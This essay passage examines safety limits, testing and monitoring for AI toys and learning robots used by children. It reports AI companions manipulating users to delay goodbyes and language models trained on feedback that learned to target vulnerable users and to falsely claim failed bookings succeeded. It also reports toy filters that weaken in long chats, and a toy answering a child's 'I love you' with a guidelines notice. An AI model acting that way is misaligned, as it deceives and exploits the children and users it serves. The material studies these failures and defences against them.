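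Secrecy can be partly checked. A filter can stop the robot from saying "don't tell your mum", but a child may keep things from her parents without being prompted. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* cites earlier research in which children were more willing to confide in a robot than in a human interviewer.

Makers' own statements about attachment are imprecise. The Republic's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* reports that Miko markets its robots with the words "Artificial Intelligence. Genuine friendship." and that one of its executives said the robots encourage children to interact with friends and family and are not meant to make a child feel attached "to the device only". A researcher could test whether children with a Miko see their friends more, but nobody could turn "only" into a limit, because it doesn't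 specify how much attachment is too much.

### A toy that cited its guidelines

A safeguard can also do harm. In 2026, Cambridge researchers studied how talking toys might affect children up to the age of five. According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, they filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio Interactive, then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. They also surveyed early years educators and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities.

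When a five-year-old told Gabbo, "I love you," the toy answered with a "friendly reminder" to "please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided" and asked how the child would like to proceed.

It isn't clear from the university's account which part of the software produced this reply, but the wording suggests a rule against romantic or sexual talk, which is sensible for a toy. If so, the safeguard worked as designed by detecting a forbidden topic and replacing whatever the toy would otherwise have said. This would be recorded as a success in a log of blocked replies. The rule's author had presumably thought about what an adult might mean by "I love you", but nobody had thought enough about what the toy should say instead to a five-year-old.

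Other replies would have passed most filters. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard, told the child not to worry because it was "a happy little bot", and asked what to talk about next. A check on tone would have rated that reply as cheerful. When another three-year-old offered the toy an imaginary present, it truthfully replied that it couldn't open the present, then changed the subject. Common Sense Media reasonably wants toys to be open with children about what AI is and isn't, but a crude rule requiring this would favour the reply that ended the child's game.

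The researchers kept the study small so they could watch the play closely. It shows that these failures happen, but not how often they happen or what they do to a child over a month, because it covered only 14 children meeting one toy for the first time. A child who got the guidelines speech every evening might be hurt, or might find it hilarious. Some children hugged and kissed Gabbo, and Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, said this might just reflect their vivid imaginations. There is also no sign that Gabbo retrained itself, so the study is evidence about safeguards on talking toys, not about robots that learn in the field.

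### What a museum robot learned from attention

A designer who can't measure whether a robot is good for a child may settle for measuring the child's attention. A camera can estimate attention every second, which gives the learning robot plenty of data. Lindsey, the museum robot, shows the effects of using attention as a reward over two months.

The robot Lindsey leads visitors around an archaeology gallery on one of four tours. It used to show the exhibits in the same order every time and ask visitors whether they wanted to hear more. It gave more than 2,300 tours in 103 days that way, but visitors completed only about 18% of them. Del Duchetto and Hanheide then let it learn which order to use and when to add a longer description.

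A program scored visitors' engagement from the camera images on a scale from 0 to 1. After each action, such as describing an exhibit, the robot averaged the scores and classed the result as low, medium or high. The reward was a random number from the matching third of the scale, so it averaged 1/6 for low engagement, 1/2 for medium and 5/6 for high. To explore, the robot added a bonus to its reward estimates for actions it had seldom tried. The bonus halved each time the number of trials quadrupled, so the robot gradually relied more on what it had learned.

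During eight weeks of learning, visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour, and the share of completed tours rose by over 30%. When the researchers restored the old fixed policy for two weeks, both figures returned to about their earlier levels. That makes it fairly likely that the learned policy caused the improvement.

Visitors' measured engagement went down while the robot, Lindsey, was learning to maximise it. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suspect that face masks interfered with the camera program. But masks would not explain why engagement was higher in the two weeks that followed, unless fewer visitors wore them by then. Lindsey may instead have kept some bored visitors who would previously have left, which would lower the average without making anyone more bored.

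The reward would have encouraged this, because it was always above zero. Twelve actions in front of a bored visitor earn an average of

$$12 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 2$$

while two actions in front of a fascinated visitor who then leaves earn $2 \times \tfrac{5}{6}$, or about 1.7. Del Duchetto and Hanheide acknowledge that their reward favours longer tours. In a museum this is mostly harmless. A tour has five or six stops, visitors can walk away, and Lindsey's list of actions contained no way of asking them to stay.

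### Learning to delay a goodbye

At home, the same reward would favour any reply that delayed a goodbye, such as the one about being lonely, which a filter might miss. The maker might also welcome this, because a child's attachment can help sell a subscription. Common Sense Media points out that some toys limit free use to 30 hours a month.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how much longer adults stay in a chat when an AI companion answers their goodbye with a manipulative reply. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a plain farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded that it existed only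 for them, they stayed for 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra time, but enjoyment didn't. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

These differences are large enough for a robot to learn from a few dozen goodbyes. If the effect were as large as that of the "one more thing" reply, the robot would need about 16 trials of each reply to tell it from a plain farewell by the usual statistical standards. At one goodbye a day, that is about a month. Telling apart two activities that please a child 60% and 50% of the time took nearly 400 trials of each. So a robot that learns from attention might discover a manipulative trick long before it discovers which game a child slightly prefers. This estimate assumes that a child reacts like these adults, who each heard the trick only once, but a child who hears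 it daily might see through it after a few evenings.

The robot wouldn't have to discover manipulative replies to goodbyes by itself, either. De Freitas and colleagues also sent farewells to six companion apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of farewells received manipulative replies, while the sixth, designed for wellbeing, produced none. *Advocates warn parents about AI toys* (The Mining Journal, 2025) reports that PIRG tested four talking toys in 2025. Two of them at times discouraged testers from leaving, according to a PIRG passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Nothing shows that the apps or the toys learned this from their users. But these findings mean that a language model may already produce such sentences now and then, and a reward for attention would make them more frequent.

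Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models in rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs up or down, and training made the approved replies more likely. In one setting, users described a temptation such as drug use to a chatbot therapist, and some of these users gave a thumbs up when it encouraged them to give in. The model learned to encourage those users even when they made up only 2% of the total, and it went on giving the rest proper advice.

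The 2% result arose because the model could distinguish users by what it read about them. Encouraging drug use with everyone would have lost it the approval of nearly all users, but it could treat the minority differently without losing the majority's approval. The reward for manipulation therefore survived however rare its targets were. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed little change because they contained nothing resembling the users the model had learned to exploit.

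Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This filtering helped in some settings and backfired in others. In a booking task, the model had learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. After filtering, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

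Later work suggests that sincere feedback can mislead a learner too. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated small language models that worked by day and retrained every night on the attempts that seemed successful. In a customer-service task, the customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. A separate program read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the training examples it passed on were failures for which the customer had said thank you. In a shopping task where users knew the outcome, a version of this program misclassified polite resignation as approval, and three of five simulated runs collapsed after the first night's training. A better version kept four of five runs close to the best achievable result for two weeks, but by day 60 it did no better than a model judging its own work.

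All of these users were simulated, and neither experiment involved a robot or a child, so we can only infer that a child's robot would learn to manipulate. The inference is plausible for a robot that can say anything and learns from one child's reactions, because the model in the experiment had to find the 2% of users who were susceptible, while this robot would have only one user to learn about. Williams and colleagues expect that training a separate model for each user would make the problem worse. However, their therapy setting drew on 76,800 different opening situations, and a home robot might hear 30 goodbyes in a month. Kiwi could not have learned this kind of manipulation however long it ran, since it chose only among difficulty levels and prepared hints.

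### Children who go along with a robot

Nobody knows what share of children would be susceptible, but there is reason to think it is well above 2%. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people answered simple visual questions alongside a group of robots. In the adult version, according to Gizmodo, three Nao robots all gave the same wrong answer in two of every three tests. Adults ignored the robots, though they often gave in to human peers who did the same. Children aged seven to nine did conform, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

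That is a single session with several robots at once, and a robot alone in a bedroom exerts no group pressure. But a child who repeats a robot's mistake about something she can see is unlikely to object to its subtler mistakes about friendship. Her agreement is poor evidence that the robot is treating her well, and a robot that learns from her reactions would count that agreement as approval. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a later paper on students and a robot's wrong answer in mathematics, also notes that children under ten tend to conform to robots, while adults have resisted conforming in many studies.

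Attachment is harder to classify as a harm. Many of the families Zhao and McEwen revisited still charged and switched on their old reading robot, although the children, by then aged seven to ten, no longer needed it. Families described feeling affection for the robot and looking after it, and some passed it on with a little ceremony, as if it were retiring. Zhao and McEwen interviewed families who had volunteered to host a robot, so the study can't show how common this is, but nothing in their account suggests that the affection hurt anyone.

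Zhao and McEwen compare such a robot to the blanket or teddy bear that comforts a small child and many people keep for years. A limit such as "the child must not become attached" would forbid the kind of attachment children form to a good teddy bear. Parents worry about attachment that replaces people, but a child's hugs look the same whether or not the robot is replacing anyone.

### Forbidding the means, or asking the parents

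People who favour approved lists and runtime checks can reasonably reply that a maker can forbid particular harms to a child without defining a happy childhood. The maker can write "never ask a child to keep a secret", "never claim to be lonely" and "never answer a goodbye with a question", and a reviewer can check a transcript against all three. *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*, from the Childhood Trust, the charity that supported the Cambridge study, reports a similar recommendation that regulators should limit toys' ability to affirm friendship with young children.

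Such rules would prevent a good deal of harm, but each forbids only one way of causing it, and a learning robot may find another. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) defines engagement manipulation more broadly, as output that steers people towards "prolonged, repeated, or unintended interaction". A limit based on this definition would cover every trick for keeping a child talking, but it would also cover harmless activities such as telling a good bedtime story.

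A narrow rule about goodbyes is easier to enforce, but it applies only if the child says goodbye. Only 12 to 23% of the conversations in the three chatbot collections that De Freitas and colleagues searched contained a farewell, and a four-year-old may wander off without one. A robot rewarded for attention could obey the rule and still learn to start a cliffhanger whenever the child looked away. A more useful rule is that the robot must never learn from how long a child stays. An inspector can check that by reading the program, without having to recognise every trick for holding a child's attention.

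Prohibitions also don't specify what the robot should do instead. If Gabbo's makers only forbade it to affirm friendship, it might respond to more children by talking about the guidelines. Someone has to write a decent reply to "I love you" and test it with five-year-olds.

Another reply is that parents should set the limits, because they know the child and because families differ in what they consider harmful. This works well for bedtimes and for topics a family would rather discuss itself, but less well when the people responsible for a child disagree. Suppose a nine-year-old has quarrelled with her best friend and talks to her robot about it every evening. Her father wants the robot to tell him what she says. Her teacher thinks she should be talking to the friend and wants the robot to drop the subject. The girl wants to keep talking to the robot and doesn't want anyone to be told.

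Each of them could write the wish as a one-sentence rule, so wording isn't the difficulty. A cautious maker might have the robot obey every prohibition anyone sets, which is always possible because a robot that keeps quiet breaks none of them. The robot would then refuse to discuss the quarrel and would report nothing. The teacher would get what she asked for, but the girl would have nobody to talk to in the evenings. The robot would also ignore the father's wish, because it is a duty to speak and not a prohibition.

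The maker could let the father decide, as parents do about most things at home. That is probably the best available rule for this quarrel. It fails if the girl tells the robot that her father hits her, so the maker would also need an exception that no parent can switch off, and an adult outside the home to receive the report.

Even then, the father and the teacher may both be guessing about what is good for her. The teacher's rule would harm her if the evening talks are helping her work out what to say to her friend, but it would protect her if the talks are taking the friend's place. The robot needs a rule tonight, and it could take weeks to find out which is happening.

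## Whether weeks of observation can show that limits hold

If families use a learning robot for a month and nobody reports any harm, that is some evidence that the robot stays within its limits. The strength of that evidence depends on how many children used the robot, how closely anyone watched them, and how much the robot changed during the month.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose a harmful event has the same probability $p$ in every session, and what happens in one session doesn't affect the others. The chance of seeing no harm in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$, so even a fairly dangerous robot can have a clean record if $n$ is small. Statisticians therefore look for the highest $p$ that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record:

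$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if no harm occurs in $n$ observations, $3/n$ is the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the record can't show that.

Kiwi, the number-game robot, spent about 14 sessions with each of 17 children, or roughly 240 sessions in all. Supposing that nobody saw any harm, the rate could still be as high as 3/240, or 1.25% a session. At that rate, the chance that a child comes to harm at least once in 14 sessions is

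$$1 - (1-0.0125)^{14} \approx 16\%$$

A month in 17 homes with no observed harm can't rule out harm to nearly one child in six. If observers had seen harm in one session, the upper bound on the rate of harm would rise to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of sessions, or 2% a session.

A failure rate of 1.25% might be acceptable if the failure is a boring game, but not if it leaves a child too frightened to sleep. To show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, a maker needs about 30,000 sessions without harm, which would take more than 2,000 children at Kiwi's pace. If 100,000 robots each ran 14 sessions a month, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 140 harmful sessions a month.

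The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every harmful event. If parents notice only one in five, 240 sessions provide only as much evidence as 48 sessions in which every event would be noticed, and the bound rises from 1.25% to 6.25%. Parents might notice almost no slow harms, such as secrecy or dependence, in which case a clean record would be very weak evidence that these harms are rare.

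### Why learning weakens the record

Sessions in one home are not independent, because they share the same child, parents and noisy kitchen. If a failed game doesn't upset a girl on Monday, one probably won't upset her on Thursday either, so Thursday's session adds less information than a session with a new child would.

Suppose some children are susceptible and come to harm within a few sessions, while the rest never do. A study of 17 children then has 17 observations, however long it lasts. Doubling the sessions per child from 14 to 28 would halve the rule-of-three bound to about 0.6% a session, but up to 16% of children could still be susceptible.

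The usual correction divides the number of sessions by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of sessions per child and $\rho$ measures how alike one child's sessions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 14 sessions each and $\rho = 0.1$, Kiwi's 240 sessions count as about 104, and the bound is 2.9%. Nobody knows $\rho$ for harm from robots, but it could be much higher than that. Differences between children accounted for 91% of the variation in engagement with Kiwi. If harm followed the same pattern, 240 sessions would count as about 19.

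If a robot's policy is frozen, its maker can collect enough sessions by recruiting more children. If the robot is learning, the policy that families observed last week is not the one running today. Kiwi's children had two or three sessions a week. If a week of learning can change the policy enough to matter, there are only two or three sessions of evidence about the policy now running in a given child's home. By the exact formula, three sessions in which the robot stays within its limits are consistent with it breaking them in as many as 63% of sessions. Pooling sessions across robots helps less than it would if the robots were frozen, because each has learned from a different child.

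A better method is to count months instead of sessions. Each robot starts with the same policy and learning rule and spends a month with one child, and the researchers record whether the child was harmed. This tests the learning rule, including every policy it produces during the month. But each child counts as a single trial. Showing that a month with the robot harms fewer than 1 child in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 children, with none harmed, and would still give the maker no evidence about the second month.

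### Toys that failed after twenty minutes

Testers who deliberately try to cause faults can find them faster than families do. The consumer group PIRG has tested talking toys this way two years in a row. Most of the toys contain models that don't learn during use, so the results are about long conversations rather than learning in the field.

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys and fully tested three, because the fourth couldn't keep an internet connection. They asked the toys about sex, drugs and violence in short chats and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. In the short chats, all three tended to dodge the questions or refer the tester to an adult.

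The toys differed more in long conversations. Curio's toy rocket, Grok, talked readily about Norse warriors but still refused to give them weapons. FoloToy's bear, Kumma, became sexually explicit. Miko 3, a small wheeled robot, had little chance to go wrong because it normally seemed to remember nothing from one question to the next. When a tester told it his favourite colour and immediately asked it to name that colour, it said it didn't know.

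OpenAI, whose model Kumma used, had already described this weakness. Murray and colleagues quote its August 2025 statement that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". They also found that the toys answered the same question differently on different occasions, and they describe their results as only a sample.

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as conversations continued (Daily Voice, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, 2026). R.J. Cross, who worked on both reports, said the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40 (KERO, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). A ten-minute test would probably have missed this weakening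 in both toys.

Some faults appeared in shorter conversations, and a toy could do well on one limit and badly on another. CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping* reports that all seven toys gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* notes, though, that one of them, the Ebloma ILY Yeti, mostly kept to its limits on mature topics.

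The panda also had a longer memory than the other toys. Cross told KERO that it could pick up a conversation a month later, and that switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards once they had weakened. So what an older brother discusses with it on Saturday could affect what it tells his sister on Sunday. Its sessions are not independent, even if nobody retrains its model. Children are more likely to have short chats than one long conversation, so it would be useful to know whether seven five-minute chats weaken the safeguards of such a toy as much as one long conversation does.

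Testing again after a year showed which makers had fixed their toys. Kumma now cut off even long inappropriate conversations, and Miko no longer tried to keep users from leaving. Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after PIRG's tests in 2025, but its bunny failed again, according to Daily Voice. But a year is a long gap between tests. Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warns that a bear bought in November may have changed by February. If faults appear at random times during the year, an annual test finds them six months late on average.

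The testers were adults who kept pressing the toys on subjects few small children would raise, so their results show what a toy can say but not how often a child would hear it. Even if testers had held ten long conversations with Kumma and found nothing wrong, the failure rate in such conversations could still be as high as 26%. The rate for ordinary families would probably be lower, since they aren't trying to make the toy fail.

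But families may run into faults that no tester thinks to look for. In the 2025 tests, Miko 3 misheard "Hey Miko, dance" as a question about dancing in *Counter-Strike*, a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and answered it. Children's speech is harder to recognise than adults', so children might trigger more errors like this.

For most of the toys, starting a new conversation should restore the filters. A robot that learns in the field could develop a similar weakness in its parameters, where it would persist in every later conversation. The PIRG tests are a good reason to test any talking robot in hour-long conversations, but they can't show whether a learning robot would develop such a weakness, or how quickly.

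### Watching for drift

If no feasible trial can show that a learning robot is safe, the maker can at least keep checking it during use. A drift monitor compares the robot's recent behaviour with a reference, such as its behaviour in tests before delivery, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much.

Suppose children fail 15% of games under the tested policy, and the designers want an alarm if this rises to 40%. One simple monitor, a version of what statisticians call a cumulative sum chart, keeps a score $S$ that starts at zero:

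$$S \leftarrow \begin{cases} S+3 & \text{if the child fails the game} \\ \max(0,\,S-1) & \text{if the child passes} \end{cases}$$

While children fail 15% of games, the passes outweigh the failures, so the score stays low. If they fail 40%, the score rises by at least 0.6 points a game on average and eventually crosses the threshold that sets off the alarm.

With a threshold of 10, the alarm comes about 14 games after the change, which is roughly one Kiwi session. But a false alarm also occurs about every 210 games, or nearly once a month in each home. A threshold of 20 reduces false alarms to one in about 5,000 games, but the robot takes about 31 games to detect a real change. In those 17 extra games, the child will fail about seven more times.

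The better threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If children in each of 1,000 homes play 187 games a month, as Kiwi's children did, the lower threshold will cause about 890 false alarms a month and the higher one about 37. A company could probably investigate 37 cases properly. If an alarm only makes the robot offer easier games for a day, 890 might be acceptable.

A monitor that compares each week with the one before will miss slow drift. If the failure rate starts at 15% and climbs by two percentage points a week, it will pass 40% in the 13th week, although no single week looks unusual. Comparing every week with a fixed reference would catch this, but it would also count welcome changes as drift. A child who has moved on to harder games may fail more often for a while, and one who pays less attention in week four may have got used to the robot.

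Monitoring works best for things that happen often and are easy to count, such as failed games. It offers much less protection against rare and serious harm, because the first alarm may come only after a child has been hurt.

Scheduled re-testing can find some of those faults earlier. Each week, the maker copies the robot's current policy and runs the copy through a fixed set of tests with no child present, which can include situations that seldom arise at home. This would have helped with the grid-world program that kept passing on its usual routes while making unsafe choices elsewhere. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence, for situations like those tested. The maker should hide some of the tests from the engineers, who may otherwise correct the robot's behaviour in those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

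### Restoring the robot but not the child

A maker that has saved earlier versions of the policy can respond to an alarm by restoring one, which engineers call a rollback. Kiwi's learners had 90 estimates in total, so the robot could have saved a copy after every game. A large neural network takes more storage, but a nightly copy might be enough.

It can be hard to know how far to roll the robot back. If the fault developed over three weeks, last night's version contains most of it. The robot's stored notes about the child may also need restoring. If the robot resumes learning from the same child with the same reward, it will probably develop the same fault again, so it is safer to keep learning off after a rollback until somebody has found the cause.

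An automatic stop can act without waiting for an engineer. The mildest stops the learning and leaves the child with a version of the robot that testers have already checked. A stronger one ends the current activity, and the strongest shuts the robot down. Shutdown suits an arm swinging out of control, but a robot that goes silent halfway through a story could distress a child who thinks of it as a friend.

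None of these measures undoes what has happened to the child. Suppose a girl has failed number games for three weeks and decided that she is bad at numbers. Engineers can restore the policy from the first day in a few seconds, but she will still avoid numbers. The restored policy may also no longer suit her, because the testers tried it with children who had not been through those three weeks. A level that she would have enjoyed on the first day might now make her give up.

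A rollback can also remove things the child liked. The robot may forget her rabbit's name or that she loves dinosaurs, and she may think her robot friend has stopped caring about her. Parents therefore need to know when a rollback has happened and what the robot was doing before it. Somebody should also check on the child a few weeks later, because the robot's records will show only that it is back to normal.

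### What long studies write down

Nobody seems to have counted how often long studies of children and robots report adverse events, meaning anything bad that happens to a participant during a study, whatever the cause. There are also few long studies.

Their reporting also varies. Pakkar and colleagues described how Kiwi frightened one boy. But the researchers who read families' conversations with a robot every night did not report how often anything went wrong, and neither did Ramnauth and colleagues in their account of the school calming room.

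A study may report no harm only because nobody asked about it, and applying the rule of three to it would then be misleading. Researchers who test medicines normally record every unwelcome event during a trial, even if they doubt that the medicine caused it, and compare the groups afterwards. Robot researchers could do the same by asking parents the same few questions after each session, such as whether the child cried, slept badly or refused to play. They would also need a comparison group, since children do all of these things without a robot.

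A study of a learning robot also needs a record of the policy. Kiwi's curves of average reward, for example, don't show which levels a particular child got in week three. A fuller log could have one line per game, with the level, the number of mistakes and the estimate before and after. That is fewer than 200 lines for an average child. If parents reported that their son had started to dread the robot, researchers could look up what it had been doing that week.

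Reviewers would then have to read the log as a whole. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a tutor whose explanations start out suitable but gradually become too advanced or repetitive. Someone reading one explanation at a time might not notice the change.

### Practising on simulated children

A simulation can include 3,000 children, more than most makers could recruit for a trial. It can also cover months, and long runs can expose faults that short ones miss. Kongsilp's simulated shopping assistant, for instance, would have looked much better in a two-week test than it did by day 60.

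A simulated child can be a few rules, such as a chance of failing each level and a boredom score that rises with repetition, or a language model instructed to behave like a five-year-old. The rules include only the reactions their designer thought of. A language model will produce more variety, but it may be too patient and articulate, and nothing prompts it to leave in the middle of a story to fetch a toy. If the robot uses a similar model, the two may also fail to anticipate the same behaviour.

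Simulating several weeks is harder still, because the designer has to decide how a month of difficult games changes a child, which is one of the things the test is supposed to find out. For example, if the simulated children recover from every failure overnight, repeated failure will never appear to harm them.

More simulated sessions can't make up for what is missing. Let $u$ be the share of real sessions in which something happens that the simulation never produces. After $n$ clean simulated sessions, the rate of harm with real children could still be as high as

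$$u + (1-u)\,\frac{3}{n}$$

If $u$ is 2%, then 30,000 clean sessions lower the bound to about 2.01%, and 300,000 lower it to 2.00%. Only observing real children can show how large $u$ is.

Simulation is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Designers can at least check whether simulated children behave like real ones in known cases. For example, the simulation would need more work if its toddlers enjoyed the robot QRIO's twentieth identical dance as much as its first.

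Researchers can check whether a simulated child reacts realistically only in situations where they have already seen how real children react. To check her reaction to a robot that pleads with her every night not to leave, they would need records of real children in that situation, and no ethics board should let them put children in it.
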